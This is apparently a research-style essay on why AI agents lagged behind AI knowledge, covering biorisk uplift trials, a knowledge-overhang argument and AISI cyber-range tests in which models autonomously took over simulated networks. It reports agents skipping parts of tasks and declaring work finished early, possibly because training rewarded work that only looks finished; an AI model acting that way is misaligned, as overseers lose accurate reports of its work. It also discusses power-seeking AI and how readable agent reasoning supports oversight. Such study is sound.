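In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues found that models improved at about the same rate on messy tasks as on tidy ones. According to a review of the paper, messiness includes irreversible mistakes and difficulty in telling whether one has succeeded. The similar rates are some evidence that practice on tidy tasks was not all that mattered, because if it were, models should have improved faster on those tasks. But the comparison only included models up to early 2025, when large-scale reinforcement learning was still new, and even the messy tasks had answers that a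 program could score.

Slow progress may also be partly an illusion. The forum post *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) describes a test in which 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, each had three attempts at reproducing a 2018 experiment. In that experiment, two programs argue about which digit an image shows by revealing a few pixels at a time to a third program, the judge. Almost every attempt by models before GPT-5 failed, but the number of requirements met, out of 14, had been rising since GPT-3.5.

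In 2023 the task would have looked useless for reinforcement learning, because every attempt was too bad for any scoring program to rank. Later models produced partly correct programs that could be ranked using the same 14 requirements. Whether a task gives useful feedback therefore depends partly on the model. This was a single task, mostly coding, so it is weak evidence that models are also getting better at choosing research questions. It does suggest that whether the output is usable yet is a poor measure of progress.

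Overall, the prediction from missing practice has held up well. Greenblatt expected models to do better on software tasks that are easy to check, and by early 2026 their advantage on those tasks was larger than he had expected.

### Patel's argument about learning on the job

Patel (2025) proposed a different bottleneck in a June essay, after spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce a podcast. The jobs were short and involved only text, such as tidying up transcripts or picking out clips to post. Patel rated the models five out of ten at them. A new human editor might start no better but would learn what the audience liked and improve over the following months, while the models stayed at five.

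Patel compares teaching a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody will learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes become, but an ordinary user can only give a model written instructions.

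A model does adapt within a session. When writing an essay with a model, Patel found that its suggestions became good after about four paragraphs of correction. By the end of the session, the model had lost everything it learned. Summaries save only part of what a model learns. Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement it had worked out with Patel because the summary left out the reason for it.

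Patel therefore estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Patel also made two forecasts at even odds, both for dates that have not yet arrived. By 2028, an AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing receipts, and by 2032, one would be able to learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role.

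In a reply to the essay, Greenblatt accepted that learning on the job was very useful but doubted that it was the main obstacle for most tasks. In software, the agents of mid-2025 couldn't match people who had only three hours, and they usually failed because they were confused or bad at acting as agents. This is a strong objection to explaining the early lag by a lack of memory. The people METR timed were also new to the job. GPT-4's failures at ten-minute tasks can't have come from an inability to learn over six months, although its small context window did make longer jobs harder.

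### Memory scores and written notes

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored models on ten abilities taken from research on human intelligence, each worth 10 points. One of them, long-term memory storage, includes recalling the gist of a story later and continuing to apply a user's correction without being reminded.

| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
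| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| All ten abilities (out of 100) | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues call long-term memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck, and compare the lack of it to amnesia. They regard long context windows as a workaround that uses a lot of computation and will fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

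But between GPT-4 and GPT-5, METR's time horizon rose roughly 34-fold while the memory score stayed at zero, so long-term storage of this kind didn't produce the improvement. The score covers only the model itself, and an agent can also use notes that its scaffold keeps.

Notes have since let agents do more than the word "workaround" suggests. Greenblatt's agents did months' worth of software work by dividing it up and leaving each other written records, and Greenblatt considers them extremely good, compared with people, at picking up a complicated project from clear notes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that by September 2026 OpenAI had a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

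So models have not hit the limit that a strong version of the memory argument would have predicted for software projects lasting several days. But Patel had made an exception for software, because so much of what a programmer needs to know is already text, and argued that summaries would prove brittle in other kinds of work. The evidence there supports the argument better. None of the six models that Epoch AI tested on its own staff's work in November 2026 met the standard for an employee. That may reflect poor judgment as much as poor memory, since a new employee with good judgment might have passed on the first day.

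*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes companies building skills into their models one at a time, and argues that this would be pointless if a system that learns like a person were close. A company might well do it anyway, to have something to sell in the meantime. Research on the missing ability continues. Google has published *The sleep framework*, a method for helping models retain new knowledge, and Sutton has founded a company with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls one of the main obstacles, the tendency of networks to lose old knowledge as they learn new things, "totally curable".

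### Low investment and the expected slowdown

From 2018 to 2023, developers improved language models mostly by scaling up pretraining, which Ord estimates grew about a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Reinforcement learning on reasoning became a focus only in 2024. If developers had simply neglected it, the first serious spending on it should have produced large gains at low cost, and further gains should have become expensive once the easy ones were gone.

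Suppose a company spends 100 units of computation on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning. Increasing the reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total only from 101 to 110, but another tenfold increase takes it to 200, and a third to 1,100. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to improve a model as much as letting it write 100 times as much text. Ord concludes that developers could make such large increases only because they started from a very low base, and that these increases would soon be impractical.

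Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) based a forecast on this reasoning. Time horizons had been doubling about every three and a half months since 2024, or growing about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before. Spending on computation hadn't accelerated to match, as one would expect if developers had found a cheap source of improvement. The post's best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 to one doubling every seven months, as before, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of that spending.

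The burst happened, but the slowdown had not clearly arrived by November 2026, when METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Greenblatt had also expected progress to be slower in 2026 than in 2025, partly because the easy gains from reinforcement learning would be used up, but by March expected it to be a decent amount faster.

A modest slowdown could be hard to see, since METR's older measurements become unreliable above 16 hours. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the horizon at 80% success seemed to jump when developers first used reinforcement learning heavily, then return to its earlier rate of growth. Continued fast progress wouldn't rule out that developers had neglected agents, because agents now help with AI research and may be making new improvements easier to find as the old ones run out.

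The excitement over AutoGPT also shows that people wanted agents, so any neglect can't have come from a lack of interest. OpenAI released its first reasoning model a year and a half after GPT-4. Patel takes the delay as a sign that even ideas that look simple in hindsight, such as training on problems with checkable answers, need a great deal of engineering. Part of what looks like low investment was probably time spent getting the method to work.

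### Whether text prediction gives a stable goal

A model that only predicts text continues the text it is given. If a long record starts with the user's goal and then has thousands of lines about a side problem, a likely continuation is more about the side problem. Pretraining never penalises the model for failing to return to the goal. If this caused the lag, agents should drift from the user's goal even when they can do every step and have all the information they need.

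Agents do drift from their tasks. Chen and colleagues say they lose "coherence", which means that an agent's actions continue to fit one developing picture of the goal and the plan. In Greenblatt's early attempts to automate safety research, Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of a task. In the later software projects, agents tended to consider themselves finished before trying the harder improvements, and Greenblatt had to remind them which measurements mattered most.

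But these models had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning, and Greenblatt suspects that poor incentives in that training explain some of the behaviour. If a scoring program gives the same score to finished work and work that only looks finished, it rewards stopping early. A model might then abandon its goal because of its reinforcement learning rather than because it started out as a predictor of text.

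The best models of late 2026 also started out as text predictors, yet Andon Labs reports that they run a simulated business steadily for a year. Text prediction therefore doesn't prevent a system from persisting. It may well have left the models of 2023 with no particular tendency to persist, but if so, what fixed this was practice at finishing tasks, so this explanation is hard to separate from missing practice.

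### Evidence that would separate them

Missing practice and low investment are compatible explanations, since developers who spend little on agents also give them little practice. But they predict different results from more spending. If the lag came mainly from low investment, spending heavily to train agents for work such as choosing research questions or running a company should bring the same rapid gains that it brought in code. If slow feedback was the main limit on practice, the gains should stay small until someone finds a quicker way to judge the results. Developers are likely to spend this money for commercial reasons, which would test the two explanations.

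Memory and practice also overlap. In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt describes learning on the job as close to reinforcement learning. He says people notice that something went well or badly and adjust, but they need far fewer examples than a model does and are better at judging their own work. On this view, a model that learned efficiently enough from each attempt would solve both problems.

The maintainers of METR's software worked much faster than outside contractors, so experience of a particular job evidently helps people a lot. To test the memory explanation, researchers could give an agent several months of work on the same software, let it keep whatever notes it liked, and compare it with a fresh copy of the same model. If the experienced agent gained a similar advantage, notes would be an adequate substitute for learning. If it gained little, Patel would be right that written notes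 leave out something important, and researchers could then repeat the test on work that involves less text, such as video editing.

Researchers could test whether an agent has forgotten its goal by interrupting it when it drifts to a side problem and asking what it is supposed to be doing. If it can't answer, it has lost the information, but if it answers correctly and then returns to the side problem, it has the information and isn't acting on it.

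## People as the route from a model's knowledge to harm

An agent that drifts from its goal is unlikely to finish a dangerous project by itself, but a person working with it can notice and correct the drift. In the retailer's database migration, the chat assistant supplied the facts, and the engineer kept the work going for three days and dealt with whatever went wrong. Someone who wanted to hurt people could divide the work the same way, so a model could be dangerous years before it could act reliably over long periods.

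Researchers have studied this mostly in biology, because a biological weapon could kill many people and because models learned a lot of biology early.

### What the model and the person each supply

A model reduces the amount a person has to read. It can explain a jargon-filled paper, combine information from dozens of sources and answer follow-up questions at any hour. Early sceptics argued that a search engine could already find the same information. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* accepts that a model can't produce new experimental results, but warns against underestimating "the power of Googling stuff better".

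A model can also help someone troubleshoot a failed experiment by suggesting likely causes from a description and perhaps a photograph. The Virology Capabilities Test measures this skill with questions whose answers are supposed to be impossible to find online. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports a score of around 52% for the leading models.

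The person supplies nearly everything else. They have to want the result enough to continue after months of failure. They have to pay for equipment, find somewhere to work, handle the materials and notice when something looks wrong. They also have to judge whether the model's advice is good, which is hardest for the people who need the advice most. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a small study from December 2025, describes a model's capabilities as neutral, and risky only because of what people intend and do.

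### Uplift is a comparison

An alarming answer from a model may add nothing to the danger, because the person might have found it anyway. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which compares a person who has the model with the same person without it:

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success without it

The comparison has to keep everything else equal, including time, money and public tools such as search engines. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of this kind for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many studies report a ratio instead of a difference. The same person can't make a first attempt both with and without the model, so most trials randomly assign people to two groups and compare the averages.

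*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word suggests an improvement, which the evidence doesn't always show. A model that gives confident wrong answers can leave people worse off than a search engine would.

### A thousand attempts

Suppose 1,000 people attempt something harmful and, without a model, 0.1% of them succeed, or one person on average. With a model, the share rises to 0.3%, or three people. The other 997 still fail, and most of them would probably say the model hadn't helped much. But if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 63% to 95%.

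Now suppose that 10 of the 1,000 are trained specialists with a 5% chance each, and the other 990 are beginners with a chance of about 0.05% each. Without a model, each group produces about half a success on average. The table shows what happens if the model triples everyone's chances, or only one group's.

| Who benefits | Successes by specialists | Successes by beginners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
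| Nobody | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Everyone | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Specialists only | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Beginners only | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

If only specialists benefit, the expected number of successes still doubles, but a trial that recruited only beginners would show no effect. The increase depends heavily on how many specialists would try. If the thousand people included one specialist instead of ten, tripling that person's chance of success would add only 0.1 expected successes.

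Such small rates are also nearly impossible to measure. A trial would need roughly 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.3%. Researchers instead test easier steps that more people can complete, or ask experts to grade written plans, and then have to argue about what the results mean for real attempts to cause harm.

### Early trials and Anthropic's decision

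In a RAND study published in 2024, 15 teams wrote plans for a hypothetical biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Gupta and colleagues report that the two groups' plans didn't differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 64% of the time). The models dated from the summer of 2023 and often refused to help.

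OpenAI ran a similar test of GPT-4 with 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In December 2024, the review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded that current models posed no immediate risk and that many of the studies were speculative or had weak methods.

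Anthropic changed its position five months later, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had, including filters aimed at biological weapons. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's own trials had found notable uplift when novices planned how to acquire such weapons, and that this contributed to the decision.

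Anthropic had concluded that it could no longer rule out Opus 4 substantially helping a beginner make a weapon. It hadn't shown that the model could take a beginner all the way to one, which would require much stronger proof. The lower standard is reasonable when trials are too small to exclude a large effect. Zhang and colleagues note that some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants.

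### Beginners at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that could be done on a computer. Ten had no science background and answered written questions, alternating between tasks with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task each, either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

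The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no models.

The models often did better alone than with the novices, presumably because some novices asked poor questions or overruled correct answers. The safeguards did little to stop the novices, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused.

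### Beginners in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial came out the same month, with a very different result. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The participants spent eight weeks of the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The virus they made is one that researchers use in gene therapy.

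The study randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the models' safety filters turned off. Participants received no training in the tasks but could attempt them as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had the internet but no models (6.6%). Forecasters had expected 27% and 12%, respectively. Because so few people succeeded, the estimate of the models' effect is imprecise. The confidence interval runs from a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

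The partial results slightly favour the models. In growing human cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. The share of participants who reached each step was higher in the model group for 21 of the 22 steps tracked across four of the tasks. After seeing the results, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

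The trial shows how much persistence people can supply. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 148 hours, while the best model available to them, GPT-5, had a time horizon of a little over two hours on METR's software tasks. But persistence wasn't enough, since people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a hand movement is easier to learn by watching it.

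### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Some readers took the trial as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people get only from practice. If so, better models wouldn't help beginners much. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) challenged this reading with an analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models.

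One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA, which takes no manual skill, and then join them in the laboratory. In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group had requested the right pieces and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, so the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made a final attempt with the right pieces and a method that could have worked. The 12 successes are 41% of that group, about double the original rate.

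The 41% may be too high as an estimate for everyone, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. But wrong advice from the models clearly explains part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what a beginner could do with a model from late 2026.

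Scientists at SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that carried out this analysis with RAND, also doubt that inexperience was ever much protection. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, draws on their combined laboratory experience of about 60 years to argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. The trial partly supports this argument, since more than half the internet group taught themselves to grow cells. But over 90% of both groups failed to complete the core tasks, even with free use of a fully equipped laboratory, which counts against it.

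Amazon's study, published by Gupta and colleagues in July 2026, covered planning for all four kinds of weapon. Participants had at most some education in the relevant science, but no degree. One group planned without a model, another used one throughout, and a third planned without a model on the first day and revised the plan with one on the second. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The model's instructions were sometimes as good as an expert teacher's, but the study confirmed a material improvement in the plans only for radiological weapons. Good instructions evidently don't always lead to a better plan, let alone a working weapon.

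### Experts with a model

Most of these studies recruited beginners. *We’re Failing to Evaluate How Biologists Could Misuse AI*, published in AI Frontiers in November 2026, argued that these studies miss the larger danger, because experts with AI assistance could do far more harm. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they will probably benefit first when a new model becomes good enough to help. A developer that waits for beginners to succeed will then learn of the danger late.

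The evidence on experts fits this argument but is limited. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, roughly doubled (1.97 times) the scores of PhD-level biologists on a written task about reconstructing a virus. In a 2026 trial with 33 participants, biologists with a model earned 64% of the available marks on average, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. The graders didn't consider even the best plans fully workable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calls these trials the most relevant evidence about risk, but notes that they follow no common standard and that only Anthropic runs them. The trials also measure only plans, and there seems to be no published controlled trial of experts using models in a laboratory.

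A test of agents suggests one reason experts might gain so much. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five leading agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics research and asked what the laboratory should do next. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, and the best of them, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the necessary knowledge. An experienced biologist could often supply such a hint where a beginner couldn't.

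The argument for studying beginners is that there are so many of them. If one person in a million would try to kill a huge number of people, there would be about 300 such people in a population of 300 million, but only 0.2 on average among 200,000 people with biology PhDs. Beginners would then carry out as many successful attacks as experts even if each were only 1/1,500 as likely to succeed.

The calculation assumes that willingness is equally rare in both groups, but the few known cases give little support to that assumption. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science. The FBI concluded that a senior researcher in US biodefence sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Two cases are too few to show how common such people are, but they make it hard to justify testing only beginners.

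### Catastrophe without an agentic AI

Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI requires a single AI system to have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. In a variant of the argument, a person supplies the planning and strategic awareness, and the AI has to contribute only the capability. The variant holds that a catastrophe requires agency somewhere in the combined system of person and AI, and that people already make long plans, understand the value of power and often seek it.

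An intelligence agency could use a model that is superb at hacking and persuasion but never sets itself a goal. Its officers would decide whom to attack, when to hide and what to do after a setback, and the model would do the skilled work. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, was used in a similar way, and its builders supplied the goals, planning and patience. If a much more capable tool can be used like this, it may be dangerous as soon as it has the skills, perhaps years before anyone builds a reliable agent.

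Whether the agent is a person or an AI system matters for prevention, even if the argument is otherwise the same as Carlsmith's. Police can arrest a person, and conspirators have to buy things and talk to each other, which gives others a chance to notice. A person can also be deterred, lose interest or die. An AI system that pursued power by itself would require different defences, such as ways to check what it is trying to do.

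It is less clear that people with non-agentic tools could cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers, since even a terrible attack might leave survivors who rebuild. A small group using AI to take permanent control of a country or the world would come closer to that, but the model would have to replace many soldiers and officials, which requires something much more like an agent.

### The limit set by willing, competent people

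The best reply to the argument is that the need for people limits the scale of the harm. Deliberate harm of this kind requires someone both willing and competent, and few people are both. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* credits the long training and strict approvals in fields such as virology with keeping the chance of misuse low. Each attacker also has limited time and attention. Copying a chat assistant is nearly free, but people still have to read the copies' answers and act on them.

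The cult Aum Shinrikyo had willing, educated members, money and years to work, yet its attempts at biological weapons failed. This failure is less reassuring about the future than about the past, because good troubleshooting would help an organisation that has motive, money and staff but keeps making technical mistakes.

The limit also applies only to deliberate attacks. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* points out that AI is increasing the number of people who attempt advanced biology, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories without proper safety measures. An accident would still require someone to persist and do the physical work, but not to intend harm.

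Capable agents weaken the limit by doing some of the skilled work themselves. Specialised biological AI models, which can predict or design things such as proteins, used to need an expert to run them. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* cites evidence that agents can now do this. That makes the tools available to beginners and lets experts test many more designs. GovAI adds that agents could help people remove the tools' safeguards. RAND, which tested seven agents on choosing the right tool for a task, also warns that agents may make lack of expertise less of a barrier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the Active Site trial, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that an agent and a tool together may have abilities that don't show up when developers test them separately.

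An agent also reduces how much persistence and attention each project takes. A chat assistant needs its user at every step, but an agent that works for a day between instructions lets one person run several projects, or continue one they would otherwise have abandoned. Each willing person can then attempt more, even if the number of willing people stays the same.

Physical work is harder to hand over to an agent. As in Branwen's argument about slow humans, the work that only a person can do limits how much an agent can speed up the whole project. In biology, that work will probably remain a large share of the total until laboratories are much more automated. An attack on a computer network involves no laboratory work, so an agent can do almost everything except decide to attack.

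## Whether stored knowledge makes the arrival of agency abrupt

A language model has already been trained on manuals, bug reports and accounts of past break-ins, so an agent built on it doesn't need to study computer networks before attacking one. If the agent lacks only the ability to work reliably through a long task, a small improvement in that ability could suddenly make it much more capable.

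The overhang argument predicts that the longer language models accumulate knowledge without agency, the more abruptly capable agents will appear. An overhang is a stock of one ingredient of capability that has little effect until a missing ingredient arrives. Here the stock is knowledge, which grew quickly from 2020 to 2024, and the missing ingredient is agency.

### The planning overhang

A 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum made this argument about planning. On the older picture of AI risk, people would build weak agents and gradually make them more intelligent. The early agents would have had about as much influence as an unimportant person who planned badly. But language models were becoming good at planning and forecasting without pursuing goals of their own. An agent that arrived later could use them to plan, so from the start it would be much better at achieving its goals.

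The post predicted that people would build agents even if others tried to restrict them and promote models that only answer questions. It suggested that it might be better to speed up research on agents and slow down the models that plan, so that agents would arrive before models became too good at planning. By the same reasoning, some safety research could backfire. For example, research into a model's inner workings might also improve its planning from slightly below human level to slightly above. People would gain little, because they could already plan about that well, but an agent that relies on the model for its plans would gain a great deal.

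The recommendation assumes that developers could have built useful agents first and added knowledge later. The failure of Karpathy's early web agent, which had no language model, suggests they couldn't. The first agents with broad knowledge weren't very capable either. AutoGPT could draw on all of GPT-4's knowledge from the day it was released, but it couldn't detect when it had finished a list of songs.

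### A grid of 100 tasks

A simple model makes the argument more precise. It has 100 tasks, one for each combination of ten levels of knowledge and ten levels of horizon, the length of task a system can handle. A system can do a task if it has at least the required level of both, so a system with knowledge level *K* and horizon level *H* can do *K* × *H* tasks.

If knowledge and the horizon rise together, the first step unlocks 1 task and the last unlocks 19. If knowledge is already complete when the horizon starts to rise, every step unlocks 10 tasks.

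| Step | New tasks, both rising together | Total | New tasks, knowledge complete first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 30 |
| 6 | 11 | 36 | 10 | 60 |
| 10 | 19 | 100 | 10 | 100 |

Both routes end at 100 tasks, but the early jump is much larger when knowledge comes first. Under the formula, one more horizon level adds *K* tasks and one more knowledge level adds *H*. A model at knowledge level 9 and horizon level 1 therefore gains nine tasks from one more horizon level but only one from one more knowledge level.

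But complete knowledge doesn't make the steps grow. The largest step in the table, 19 tasks, occurs when both levels rise together. Stored knowledge can produce a bigger jump only if the horizon rises several levels at once or many tasks require the same horizon level. A model that went straight from horizon level 2 to level 6 would gain 40 tasks if its knowledge were complete, but only 8 if its knowledge were at level 2.

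### Christiano's dry tinder

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had helped to start ARC Evals, argued that agency might improve by several levels in quick succession. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they were spending only millions on turning those models into agents, there were probably many cheap improvements left to make. Christiano called this "dry tinder", because once agents looked profitable, companies would quickly invest more and soon use up the easy improvements.

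That gave Christiano a reason not to fear early progress on agents. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day, because fewer easy improvements would be left. For technical safety work, a day with very powerful systems was worth perhaps two earlier days, since researchers would have more to study. The half day gained later would therefore be worth about as much as the day lost earlier. Christiano considered a later slowdown of anywhere from zero to 0.9 days plausible, so the result could range from a pure loss to a clear gain. The practical conclusion was that evaluators should publish what they learn about agents' abilities, even if this attracts some investment.

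Christiano also thought that agents built from language models were unusually safe. A scaffold divides a task into steps that people can read, and at each step the model does roughly what it expects a person to approve of. The system can also reach a given level of ability with a weaker model.

One commenter objected that people would not get agents of this kind, because AutoGPT didn't work and dividing tasks into readable pieces hardly improved results on anything. The commenter expected developers to train agents end to end instead, using reinforcement learning on long tasks in complicated environments. Such agents could do more of their planning internally, where it would be hard to inspect. Investment in agents would then speed up progress without the safety benefits. Christiano replied that end-to-end training would probably make only a marginal difference to how well agents worked.

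The commenter was right about the training, which is largely what made agents useful. As Christiano predicted, models also gained more and more from writing out their reasoning and using tools, so people can still read much of what an agent does. But training that rewards only the result doesn't particularly encourage a model to write down everything that influenced it.

### No single jump in the time horizon

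If stored knowledge had made agency arrive abruptly, there should be a sudden jump in METR's time horizons. The horizons grew faster from 2024, but in the year to February 2026 each leading model's horizon was at most about two and a half times that of the previous one. If each level on the grid is a doubling, that is roughly one level at a time.

The steady rise in the time horizon is decent evidence against a sudden jump in agency, at least in software. It is weaker evidence about the effect of stored knowledge, because a time horizon measures only the length of tasks, and the overhang argument is about how much becomes possible at each length. A steady rise could still produce sudden changes in particular fields, and in 2026 sudden changes followed in computer security and mathematics.

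### The UK institute's simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an attacker to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

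The number of steps completed rose more gradually. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, which had never finished the range, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

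Both networks were small and undefended, and had weaknesses that AISI had planted. AISI then spent five months on a harder one, Zero Energy, which follows many of the best practices for defending a network and has no planted weaknesses. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results that AISI published on December 1. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy to last much longer.

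Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore a poor guide to how an attack on a real company would go. The model's safeguards were also off, but this can't explain the gap between the models, because all three ran without safeguards, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

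Tests that give partial credit show a smaller change. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, average success on attacks that a model has to carry out from beginning to end rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On the hard challenges in a separate test using real software and hardware, it rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group. An improvement of this size can look like a jump from never to always when only complete success counts. A model that gets through each stage of a ten-stage attack 70% of the time completes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 97% per stage, it completes 74% of attacks.

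### What caused the cyber results

Capability can jump without a new model when an existing one is given more compute. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones on a budget under 30 million tokens. For the leading models, raising the budget per task from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the cyber time horizon at 80% success from about 2 hours to 14. Anyone with access to these models can get this gain of nearly three doublings by paying for more tokens. An existing model can therefore have an overhang that stays hidden until somebody spends enough on tokens.

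Compute alone wasn't enough, though. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had the same 100 million tokens as Mythos Preview and still didn't finish The Last Ones. On Zero Energy, the median run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, but cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

Stored knowledge probably mattered more in the spring than in December. AISI also uses narrower tasks to test individual skills, such as breaking into a website. Mythos Preview solved the six longest of these tasks every time, but even its later version completed the 32-step attack in only 6 of 10 attempts. The model had many of the necessary skills before it could reliably combine them, as we would expect if the overhang argument were right.

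On Zero Energy, the models couldn't simply follow a known route. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its ranges before. This partly reflects agency, because an agent has to notice what it doesn't know and find it out. But it also takes technical skill, and Irregular's results suggest that skill at finding flaws in real systems improved at the same time.

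According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees cyber ability as increasingly a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming. That makes better agency the most likely main cause of the jump in cyber results, with larger budgets multiplying its effect. But when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 rose well above AISI's earlier cyber trend, METR's software horizons stayed close to their own earlier trend. If better agency had caused the whole jump, software horizons should have jumped too. AISI couldn't tell whether the cyber results were a one-off or the start of a faster trend, and its longest task, at 12 hours, was too short to show the models' limits.

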